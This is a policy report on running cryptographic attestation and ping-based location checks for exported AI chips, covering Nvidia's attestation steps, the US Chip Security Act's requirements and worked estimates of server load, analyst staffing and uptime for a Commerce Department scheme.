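# Government capacity to run attestation systems for AI chips

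## How chip attestation works and what running it involves

Attestation lets a computer chip prove remotely which individual device it is and what software it runs. The chip holds a secret number, its device key, and uses it to sign a statement about itself. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, offers attestation so that customers can confirm that a machine is genuine before they send it sensitive data. Policy researchers and members of Congress want to use the same mechanism to check that advanced chips sold abroad are still at the location and with the buyer named on the export licence. The proposed Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory. Someone would have to run the servers, look after the keys, keep the records and investigate failures, and whether a government could do so depends on what each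 task involves.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the restrictions, has trouble tracking chips after the first sale. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, measured in the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In number of chips, the median is 466,000 and the interval runs from 211,000 to just under 1.1 million. The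 range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press reports add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power has been discovered, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

BIS already makes end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where, and with whom, its licence says. But an inspector in a data centre mostly sees server cases and their labels, which can be copied. According to a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald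 (2026) recount the case in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip, which a dummy server can't provide because it has no device key to sign with.

### One check from start to finish

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service is a working example. Nvidia itself acts as the verifier, the party that checks a chip's attestation, using servers in the cloud. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes two services that support it. One publishes reference values, which are the approved firmware and software measurements. The other handles revocation, which means declaring that a key or certificate is no longer trustworthy, for example after a theft. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the steps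 of a check in order, and Nvidia's manuals supply most of the detail.

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, or nonce. The chip's reply has to contain that number, so nobody can record a good reply today and play it back after the chip has gone.
2. Driver software passes the request to a processor inside the chip, which returns measurements of the driver and of the chip's start-up firmware. A measurement is a short string computed from the code, and it changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together with its device key.
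3. The chip's certificate comes with the report. This is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. The verifier follows the signatures upward from the chip's certificate, through any intermediate ones, to a root certificate that it already holds.
4. The verifier asks whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in that chain. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes this as a real-time lookup. The query can carry a nonce of its own, which stops a cheat from replaying an old "good" answer.
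5. With the public key from the certificate, the verifier checks the signature on the report. If it fits, the report came from this chip and nobody changed it on the way.
6. The verifier fetches the reference values for the chip's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the measurements. Each version has its own file: NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 is one of the identifiers on a wiki page of the IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force.

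The verifier then issues its result. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service describes this as a signed token, so the recipient can confirm where it came from.

The verdict contains more than pass or fail. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists separate entries for the status of each certificate, the freshness of the revocation reply and the reason for any revocation. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists many errors, including a missing file on the owner's machine, a reference file with no measurements in it, and a driver that Nvidia has revoked and the owner must replace. None of these errors has anything to do with smuggling. A data centre can fail the check because it was slow to replace an old driver, while a smuggled chip with up-to-date software passes.

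Other organisations can do the checking too. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that customers run on their own machines, and Intel offers a similar option in its attestation product. Both still get their reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. A government agency that set up its own checking servers this way would control the comparison but depend on the chipmaker for that data.

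### The roles in RFC 9334

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives engineers a common vocabulary for this division of labour by defining the roles in remote attestation. It was published by the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, as an informational document, not an Internet standard. The table adds a likely holder of each role in an export-control scheme.

| Role | What it does | In Nvidia's service | In an export-control scheme |
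|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The chip | The exported chip |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a verdict | Nvidia, or a customer with local software | The chipmaker, a contractor or an agency |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's keys and abilities | Nvidia, through device certificates | The chipmaker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | Nvidia | The chipmaker, perhaps with an agency's approval |
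| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | A customer about to send data | BIS |

One body can hold several roles, and Nvidia currently holds three. Birkholz and colleagues also name a "verifier owner", who sets the policy for what counts as a pass. An agency could keep control of that policy even if a company ran every server.

They also describe two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" model, the attester obtains a verdict from the verifier and shows it to the relying party, as a traveller shows a passport. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The choice matters for a small agency because the background-check model would require BIS to handle every exchange. Under the passport model, a chip owner could have Nvidia check the chips and then file the signed verdicts with BIS, which would need software to read them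 but no servers that communicate with the chips.

### Adding a location

A chip in the wrong country can pass every step above because the signed report doesn't include its location. Ping-based location verification uses message timing to check where a chip is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how this would work for export controls. Landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known locations, exchange signed messages with chips and time the exchange.

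The arithmetic is short. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a reply arrives 10 ms after the landmark server sent its challenge, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. In general:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per ms

Several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must lie where they overlap.

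An owner who wants to cheat can easily add delay by holding the reply back or sending it by a longer route. That enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, but making the chip look nearer would require a signal faster than light in fibre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A fast reply to a landmark in a permitted country places the chip near that landmark, but a slow reply does not show whether the chip is in a forbidden country. So the sensible rule is to require proof that the chip is close enough to an approved place, and to treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to ask questions.

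IAPS tests this using real internet timings and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a chip in a Tokyo data centre takes 4.665 ms one way, so the chip could be at most 933 km from the landmark, which makes China implausible. If a Japanese buyer has quietly resold the chip to Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 ms, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, but routing and other delays account for most of the time. The regulator cannot tell from this where the chip is, only that the test has not confirmed it is in Japan.

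Signals can travel faster than 200 km per millisecond, since radio and laser links through air or space can approach 300. A regulator who wants a limit that nobody can beat has to use the higher figure. The measurement would then show only that the chip in Tokyo is within 1,400 km of Osaka, which again includes Shanghai. IAPS expects that with the higher figure, chips that are where their owners say they are would often fail to prove it, perhaps in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would probably solve the problem for Tokyo, but a wider scheme needs landmarks placed with the same care around every border that matters.

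A private optical line ("dark fibre") can make a chip appear nearer than it is if the location method infers distance from typical internet delays. Those delays are well above the physical minimum, so signals on a private line can arrive sooner. IAPS estimates that such a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. That is not much for a smuggler with a large cluster. The line would not defeat the 200 km calculation, because its signals still travel at the speed of light in fibre, but that calculation alone cannot distinguish between two cities about 100 km apart unless a landmark is very close.

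The method also assumes that the chip itself produced the signature and that the landmarks can be trusted. If someone extracted a chip's device key, an accomplice near the landmark could answer in the chip's place, which is why Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by physical quirks instead. An attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent position by around 700 km, according to research that IAPS cites.

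The precision of the location estimate depends mostly on how many landmarks are nearby. Alpay and Alpay timed signals between rented AI chips and a public network of measurement probes. They located one chip to within 44 km of its claimed data centre and another, in an area with more distant probes, to within 270 km. In both cases they correctly rejected all 11 false locations they tried. For the 44 km result they first had to discard a probe that reported a physically impossible reply time, apparently because its registered location was wrong, so operators also need to keep landmark records accurate. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), an article about Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software.

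Avellar and Grunewald note that attestation works only once a chip has been installed and connected to a network, so it cannot catch a diversion during shipping or storage as it happens. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than attestation in any of them. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement, especially for following up.

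### Four jobs

The operator of an attestation scheme has four jobs: managing keys and reference values, running the servers that check attestations, maintaining the chip registry, and following up failed checks.

Managing keys and reference values starts at the factory. Someone has to give each chip a unique key, certify that key, protect the root key that every certificate depends on, approve new measurements with each driver release, and revoke any keys, certificates or measurements that can no longer be trusted. The amount of work depends on the chipmaker's release schedule, not on the agency's plans.

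Whoever runs the checking servers must keep the verifier and the landmark servers online, secure and fast. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier as one way attestation can fail. An official who sees only that no verdict has arrived may struggle to tell a server outage from a chip that has stopped responding. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers set up the landmark network and that exporters or end users start the checks when BIS asks for them.

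The chip registry records each covered chip's owner, approved location and status. Without one, a verifier can establish that a chip is within 300 km of Kuala Lumpur but not whether it is allowed to be there. BIS's existing records are not a substitute, because licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a given data centre today. Nvidia's service collects the network address and unique identity of every chip it checks, which would be a start, but neither shows who is supposed to own the chip. Resales are even harder to record because, Avellar and Grunewald say, BIS would need re-exporters and foreign governments to cooperate, and they may not do so everywhere.

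When a chip fails a check, investigators have to find out why. The cause may be an old driver, a congested cable or a chip in the wrong country. They can question the owner, direct a video tour of the data centre or send an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring the owner to ship the chip within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. If investigators confirm a violation, BIS can impose civil penalties and the Justice Department can prosecute.

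An organisation may be able to do one of these jobs but not another. Nvidia already manages keys and runs checking servers for its own chips, but it cannot fine smugglers, while BIS can fine them but has none of Nvidia's signing keys. A government laboratory with excellent cryptographers might be well placed to audit the key management but have nobody to send to a warehouse in Malaysia.

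## What pending US law would require of the Commerce Department

By early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring checks on exported AI chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual defence bill. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this the first sign of Scott's support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott was the last holdout. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text will very probably become law.

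As of 4 December, the leaders had not released that text. Faisal says the chip-security part would order Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce could still choose between electronic checks and counting the machines. The deal could still change. A year earlier, another chip export measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

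### How the wording has changed

The most detailed guide to the possible requirements is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan submitted in June for the House's version of the defence bill. It is a proposal, and the final wording may differ. In July, the measure's backers got it into the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators support, according to a news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech* (2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

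Huizenga's text is looser than the bill Congress started with, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. That bill gave exporters 180 days to fit covered chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. An August 2025 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clause.

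| Version | Deadline | What an exported chip would need | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification | Licence holders must report diversion, tampering or a wrong location |
| House amendment, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification | Licence holders have a duty to notify |
| House committee text, March 2026 | One year | A mechanism that enables reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The final rule must require reports of failed checks to BIS |
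| House amendment, June 2026 | One year | A mechanism that enables reliable verification, as far as this fits Commerce's own recommendations | The final rule may require such reports |

Under the March 2026 text, Commerce's requirements for chips would have to go as far as is practicable. The June text replaces that standard with whatever Commerce recommends in its own report to Congress. If the report recommends warehouse audits instead of electronic checks, a rule that requires only audits would comply with the law.

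### The timetable

The House Rules Committee's June text would count all deadlines from the day the president signs the bill. Commerce would have to begin assessing possible mechanisms that same day, report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within one year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027, the proposed rules on 27 September 2027 and the final rule on 31 December 2027.

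Commerce would have 60 days between the report and the proposed rule, and 95 days between the proposed rule and the final one. In those 95 days it would have to gather comments from chipmakers, distributors, security experts and foreign customers, consult other departments and finish the rule. It would also have to settle how the scheme works in countries whose privacy or data-localisation laws restrict sending records abroad. The one-year deadline applies to both the rule and the requirement, and the text includes no phase-in period for companies.

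Two years after enactment, and then annually for three years, Commerce would have to assess whether the mechanisms need strengthening. Each assessment would have to cover the mechanisms' cost, their effect on chip performance, any security vulnerabilities they might introduce, and what it would cost a smuggler to defeat them at scale. Making that last estimate would require people who know how to attack hardware. Commerce could make stronger mechanisms compulsory up to two years after an assessment, so, assuming the same signing date, the first of these requirements might not take effect until the end of 2030.

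The requirement covers chips and computers in the export classifications for advanced AI hardware, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and anything inside the United States. It applies to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, so on its face it would not cover a chip that went abroad before the rule and has stayed with the same owner.

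### Four mechanisms, and who would do the work

Commerce could satisfy the law with one or more of four kinds of "chip security mechanism": on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations by companies, ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, and anything else that the Secretary of Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce could also vary the mechanism by region and company. For example, it might accept a signed statement from a large American cloud company but require location checks from a little-known reseller in Southeast Asia.

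The June text assigns few of the jobs outright. The table shows where they would most naturally fall.

| Mechanism | Keys and reference values | Checking servers | Chip registry | Following up failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audits | Not needed | Not needed | The owner's inventory, plus a Commerce record if Commerce chooses to keep one | The auditor or owner looks for missing chips; BIS investigates |
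| Company attestations | Not needed | Not needed | The company's own inventory, plus an optional Commerce record | The company searches first; BIS investigates |
| Ping-based location verification | The chipmaker | Nobody named | Approved locations from exporters, plus an optional Commerce record | The owner repairs or explains; BIS investigates |
| Other mechanisms | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Depends on the design, plus an optional Commerce record | BIS investigates |

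Audits and company attestations need no cryptography, so an agency running a scheme based on them would need investigators but no engineers. Of the mechanisms named in the text, only ping-based verification needs servers running around the clock and the technical work described earlier.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The owner might leave replica servers in its place, like those described in the Super Micro indictment. The wording allows Commerce to require surprise visits, but Commerce would have to write that into the rule itself. The text also doesn't specify who the auditors would be, so they could be BIS officers, the exporter's staff or a private firm.

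### Two meanings of "attestation"

In the bill, "attestation" means a company's statement that all its covered chips are accounted for, not cryptographic attestation. The House Rules Committee's earlier *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) used the clearer word "certifications" in the same place.

A verifier can check a chip's signature mathematically, and forging a chip's attestation requires extracting a device key or breaking the hardware's protections. A company's attestation is a promise by its managers, so its reliability depends on their honesty and record-keeping. However, a company with assets in the United States can be fined for a false statement, and its attestation can cover chips that are in storage or switched off, which can't answer a remote challenge. A careful company might use chip attestation to support its own statement, but the June text doesn't require it to.

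The company would have to be based in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that is, or be an entity that the Secretary considers reliable. The 2025 draft didn't include this last category. For American companies and their subsidiaries, the Secretary would also have to find that they verifiably certify continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The wording mentions only those companies, so it is unclear whether a foreign entity accepted as "reliable" would have to meet the same requirement. Commerce would therefore have to vet companies, even though the companies do the counting.

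### What Commerce could leave undone

Commerce's workload depends heavily on which clauses use "shall" and which use "may". Under the "shall" clauses, Commerce would have to carry out the assessments, write the reports, issue the rules, keep the list of covered products up to date, compare foreign chips with American ones every year, and require a mechanism that makes verification possible.

The law would allow, but not require, the Secretary of Commerce to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is. The Secretary could also keep a registry of covered chips, with the location and current user of each. To fill it, the Secretary could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips, which would let BIS obtain data it doesn't have today. But Commerce could comply with the law without ever checking a chip or opening a registry. The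 law mostly requires analysis and rule-writing and leaves the day-to-day running of a scheme largely optional, which affects who would end up verifying.

Commerce could also choose whether to require reporting. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, or when there is evidence of tampering. If Commerce left this out, a data centre in Malaysia could fail its location checks for months without any duty under this text to tell BIS. If Commerce included it, the volume of reports could be large, because a failed check would count even if the cause was a congested cable. The text would allow owners "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting, and the rule would have to define how long that is. A short period would send BIS many reports of harmless faults, while a long one would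 give smugglers more time before BIS was told.

The Secretary could also waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme. Congress would have to get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

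Several limits in the bill protect chipmakers. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, geofencing, which would stop it working outside a permitted area, or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. It also does not direct Commerce to impose the rules on contract manufacturers that fabricate chips to someone else's design. These clauses do not prohibit Commerce from imposing such requirements, and the bill preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. In practice, the clauses steer Commerce towards software and firmware, and therefore towards the device keys that chips already contain.

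### No money and no named operator

The House Rules Committee's June text authorises no money for these requirements. It creates no posts, gives Commerce no special hiring power and sets no company fee to help cover the cost. Even if the NDAA did authorise a sum, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. Commerce would have to staff the work from BIS's existing budget or ask for more money. The text requires Commerce to consult outside experts, including some from universities and federally funded research centres, but it doesn't pay them or give them anything to run.

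The bill also doesn't say who would operate the landmark servers. It refers only to "a trusted landmark server" and doesn't define "trusted". Commerce could build the network, hire a contractor or leave it to chipmakers, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. If Nvidia ran the servers, Commerce could use its power to collect information to demand the results for a chip record. But the rule would still need standards for where the servers are located, who may have physical access to them and how to detect a compromised one. The timetable allows 270 days to draft these standards, which involve engineering decisions.

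### The dispute over untested mandates

Supporters argue that officials know too little about where exported chips go. Autumn Dorsey, then a policy analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) that "we have no idea where they go", and presents location verification as a practical way to find out. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it reaches. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed all three chip bills. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying the bills would give the government the "necessary tools and mechanisms". Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that companies tracking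 shipments of sensitive technology also back the bill. These companies presumably stand to gain business from it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, objects that Congress would mandate untested technology. If a check is unreliable, honest buyers get accused or delayed, and some may turn to foreign suppliers. A new firmware function can also give attackers a new way into the chip.

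Nvidia has weakened part of this objection. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that the company had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. At the end of that month, Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) would have to install Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring program that can help them show US auditors where their processors are. Alpay and Alpay's measurements on rented chips also weaken the objection. So does the bill's wording, because the bill requires only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment and lets Commerce fall back on audits, which are generally considered tested.

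The objection is stronger against Commerce's ability to run the system than against the chips. Nvidia can locate a cooperative customer's processors, but that is little evidence that Commerce can judge millions of results, some from owners trying to cheat, and tell a fault from a theft. A trial with a few exporters and a few landmark servers would provide evidence on that, but the June text doesn't require one before the final rule. The flexibility that answers the industry's complaint also has a drawback for the bill's supporters, because Commerce could lawfully choose audits and company attestations instead if it doubts its ability to run location checks.

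## Estimating the load, uptime, staff and cost of an attestation service

Whether Commerce should run location checks itself depends partly on how big the job is. This example assumes a scheme that checks five million exported chips daily. Each month, 0.1 percent of the chips fail without an immediately obvious cause. An analyst spends two hours on each of these failures, 1 percent of them require a visit, and an employee works 1,700 hours a year. These assumptions are illustrative, as are the other round numbers below without a source.

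Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 processors, according to company figures in Voltgrid News. Five million processors would be roughly fifty times as many. For 100,000 processors, the same assumptions give 100 unexplained failures a month, enough work for one or two analysts.

### Load on the servers

Daily checks of five million chips come to about 58 requests a second, and hourly checks to about 1,390. Neither is much for a web service. Suppose each check involves ten signatures, counting the certificates, the chip's report and the revocation replies, and one processor core can verify 1,000 signatures a second. Daily checks would then keep a little over half of one core busy, and hourly checks would need 14 cores, which is fewer than a single modern server has.

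Peak load could be much higher than the average. If every data centre scheduled its daily check for midnight and all the requests arrived within ten minutes, the servers would face about 8,300 requests a second instead of 58. The operator can avoid this by giving each chip its own time slot. A similar surge could follow an outage if every chip that missed its slot tried again at once, so chips should also wait a random time before retrying.

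Location checks add more traffic. In an outline of how a landmark network could work, IAPS proposes that each landmark time about 20 messages in a row and keep only the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow messages down. If five landmarks measure each chip, one location check takes 100 messages. Daily checks would produce about 5,800 messages a second, and hourly checks about 139,000. Spread evenly over 80 landmarks, that is 72 or 1,740 a second for each. A landmark beside a large cluster of data centres would get more than this average. Overload would do more damage to a landmark than to an ordinary website, because a landmark that is slow to record a reply measures too long a delay, which makes the chip look further away than it is.

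### Load on the analysts

Failures are a bigger problem than requests. If 0.1 percent of five million chips fail each month, analysts have 5,000 cases to look at. At two hours each, that is 120,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about 71 people. One case in a hundred needs a visit, which makes 600 visits a year. In general:

analysts = chips × monthly failure rate × hours per case × 12 ÷ 1,700

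Doubling any of the first three doubles the number of analysts. Export records should give the number of chips to within about a factor of two, but the failure rate could easily be ten times higher or lower than 0.1 percent. The number of cases also depends on whether chips fail one at a time or together.

| Chips that fail each month | How they fail | Cases a month | Analysts | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
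| 0.01% | One at a time | 500 | 7 | 60 |
| 0.1% | One at a time | 5,000 | 71 | 600 |
| 1% | One at a time | 50,000 | 706 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | In whole servers of 8 chips | 625 | 9 | 75 |
| 0.1% | In whole racks of 72 chips | 69 | 1 | 8 |

Grouping lets an analyst find the cause of a problem once for many chips, because AI chips share equipment. An outdated driver usually affects every chip in a server, and a badly configured firewall can cut off a whole building. In its original study, IAPS expects that regulators would prefer to monitor groups of chips, such as those one customer bought or one company shipped.

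If chips fail independently, though, grouping the failures by server or rack saves almost nothing. Five thousand failures scattered at random would land in about 4,980 different eight-chip servers, or about 4,830 different racks. An agency therefore needs to know how often chips fail and whether they fail together before it hires anyone. It could measure both in a trial of a few months.

The two-hour average could also mislead. Most cases might take 20 minutes, because the owner updates a driver and the chip passes. But if 1 percent of cases turn into investigations of 200 hours each, those alone would add two hours to the average and double the staff needed to about 141.

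### Where false alarms come from

Individual readings are noisy. In the IAPS outline, landmarks at known locations measure the delays between one another and use the results to estimate the greatest distance consistent with each delay. They set that limit so that about 95 percent of past observations fall within it. With five landmarks and independent errors, about 23 percent of checks on chips at their declared locations would include at least one reading whose limit is shorter than the chip's true distance.

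IAPS handles this by using a method that tolerates some wrong landmarks and by flagging a chip only when suspicious readings persist over hours or days. Requiring repeated failures greatly reduces false alarms from random noise. If temporary network trouble caused 1 percent of daily checks to fail, there would be 50,000 failures a day, more than any agency could investigate. If analysts open a case only after three failures in a row, and each day's failure is independent of the last, they get about five cases a day, or 150 a month.

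In practice, a firewall that blocks the check on Monday will probably block it on Tuesday too. Repeating the check filters out failures caused by congestion but not lasting faults, so the 0.1 percent in the example should be taken as the rate of lasting faults. Waiting three days before opening a case adds little risk, since a smuggler needs longer than that to remove a rack of servers, ship it and set it up again.

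Errors in the chip registry would also cause false alarms. If 1 percent of the entries named the wrong data centre, 50,000 legitimately held chips would appear to be in the wrong place. Staff clearing 5,000 cases a month would need ten months to get through them before they could start looking for smuggled chips. An agency would do better to spend its first months correcting records with owners than accusing them.

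The example so far assumes no smuggling. If covered chips continued to be smuggled at the rate estimated for 2024 and 2025, about 19,000 a month by the figure Tavenner cites, they would produce nearly four times as many failures as the 5,000 false alarms. Handling each chip as a separate case would require another 265 analysts.

Smugglers tend to deal in bulk, however, so the number of cases would be far smaller. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests one Singaporean cloud provider has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. A gap like that would be a single case, although it would take much longer than two hours.

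If the scheme worked, most cases would be false alarms. If it cut smuggling by 99 percent, for example, about 190 of the roughly 5,190 failures each month, or one in 27, would come from smuggled chips. Managers would have to keep analysts alert through long runs of harmless faults and defend the budget of a unit whose investigations seldom find smuggling.

### Flags and permits

The uptime a service needs depends on what happens to a chip that misses a check. In a flagging system, the verifier marks the chip's record and the chip keeps working. In a permit system, the chip slows down or stops unless it periodically receives a new signed permit from the verifier.

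The pending US bill does not require a permit system, but researchers have discussed several versions. One is "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. IAPS compares this to printer cartridges that work only in the region where they were sold. A milder version would slow the chip's data exchange with other chips until its owner provides an explanation. The later IAPS outline supports slowing or deactivating chips only after thorough tests of the system's accuracy and security.

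Engineers express uptime as availability, the share of time a service works. An availability of 99.9 percent allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and 99.99 percent allows about 53 minutes. In a flagging system with daily checks, even 8.8 hours of downtime does little harm. The operator knows its own servers were down, ignores the missing replies and runs the checks the next day. An outage of several days would give a smuggler a head start, but the operator would still find the chips missing when the servers came back.

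In a permit system, the same outage stops customers' computers. The table assumes that all of a year's downtime occurs in a single outage, that permit expiry times are evenly spread, and that each chip requests a new permit only when its old one expires.

| Availability | Downtime a year | Chips stopped, with one-day permits | Chips stopped, with 30-day permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours | All 5 million | 608,000 |
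| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 1.8 million | 61,000 |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 183,000 | 6,100 |

With one-day permits and 99.9 percent availability, customers would lose about eight million chip-hours before the servers came back online. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that is $16 million, not counting training runs that crash because a few of their chips have stopped. This loss would fall entirely on honest customers, since smugglers have presumably found ways to run their chips without permits.

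Long permits and early renewal can remove most of the risk that an outage will stop chips from working. If chips with 30-day permits request a new one a week before the old one expires, an outage has to last more than a week to stop any of them. Long permits also slow enforcement, because a stolen chip could keep working for up to a month on its last permit. Shorter permits would stop stolen chips sooner but require a very reliable service, so an agency that doubts its own uptime should prefer long ones.

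Short permits also make denial-of-service attacks more damaging. These attacks flood a server with traffic so that it cannot answer anyone else. IAPS expects repeated measurements to limit the damage, because most such attacks last only hours. That reasoning holds for flags and long permits, but with short permits, an attacker who blocked the verifier for a few hours could shut down data centres in several countries.

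### Staffing a service around the clock

Staffing one desk day and night takes about five people (8,760 hours in a year ÷ 1,700 hours worked per person). If two people must always be present, perhaps because no employee may handle a signing key alone, it takes about ten.

A flagging service may not need such a desk. Its engineers can work office hours and take turns to be on call, because an allowance of 8.8 hours of downtime a year leaves room for several overnight outages. If the allowance is 53 minutes, an engineer who takes half an hour to wake up, log in and understand the problem uses more than half of it on one incident. A service with that target needs duplicate servers in different places that take over automatically, as well as staff who are already awake.

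Each check depends on the verifier's servers, a source of reference values and a revocation service. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three are available together only 99.7 percent of the time, which means about 26 hours of downtime a year. An agency whose own servers never fail could still miss its uptime target because the chipmaker's servers do. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping copies of reference values, which change only with new software versions. Reusing old revocation data is riskier, because the verifier will accept a stolen key until it receives the revocation.

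A verifier that serves both officials and commercial customers would need the higher uptime standard even if the government only wanted flags. Customers who wait for a chip to pass before sending it data would have to stop work during an outage, just as they would under a permit system. Nvidia already has to meet those customers' needs, but a separate government service that only collected flags could tolerate much more downtime.

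### CSET's comparison with physical inspections

The alternative to an attestation service is to send people to inspect the chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or timed messages. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

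Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Other research helps explain the security problems. IAPS says that equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use AI to create a false video feed.

The CSET researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. This standard is stricter than the pending bill, which would let Commerce accept a company's own inventory.

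The simulation mentioned earlier compared the two methods that had passed, inspections and ping-based verification, and inspections never did better per dollar. For each of at least 10 million scenarios, it modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips the method could be expected to detect.

The worked example suggests why the result is so lopsided. Suppose the five million chips are in 5,000 data centres with 1,000 chips each, and a visit takes two officers a week, or 80 hours of work. Visiting every site once a year would need about 235 officers, and a smuggler who moved the chips the day after a visit would have a year before the next one. Monthly visits would shorten that to a month but need about 2,800 officers. The remote scheme checks every chip daily, with 71 analysts to deal with the alarms and about 28 officers to make the 600 visits.

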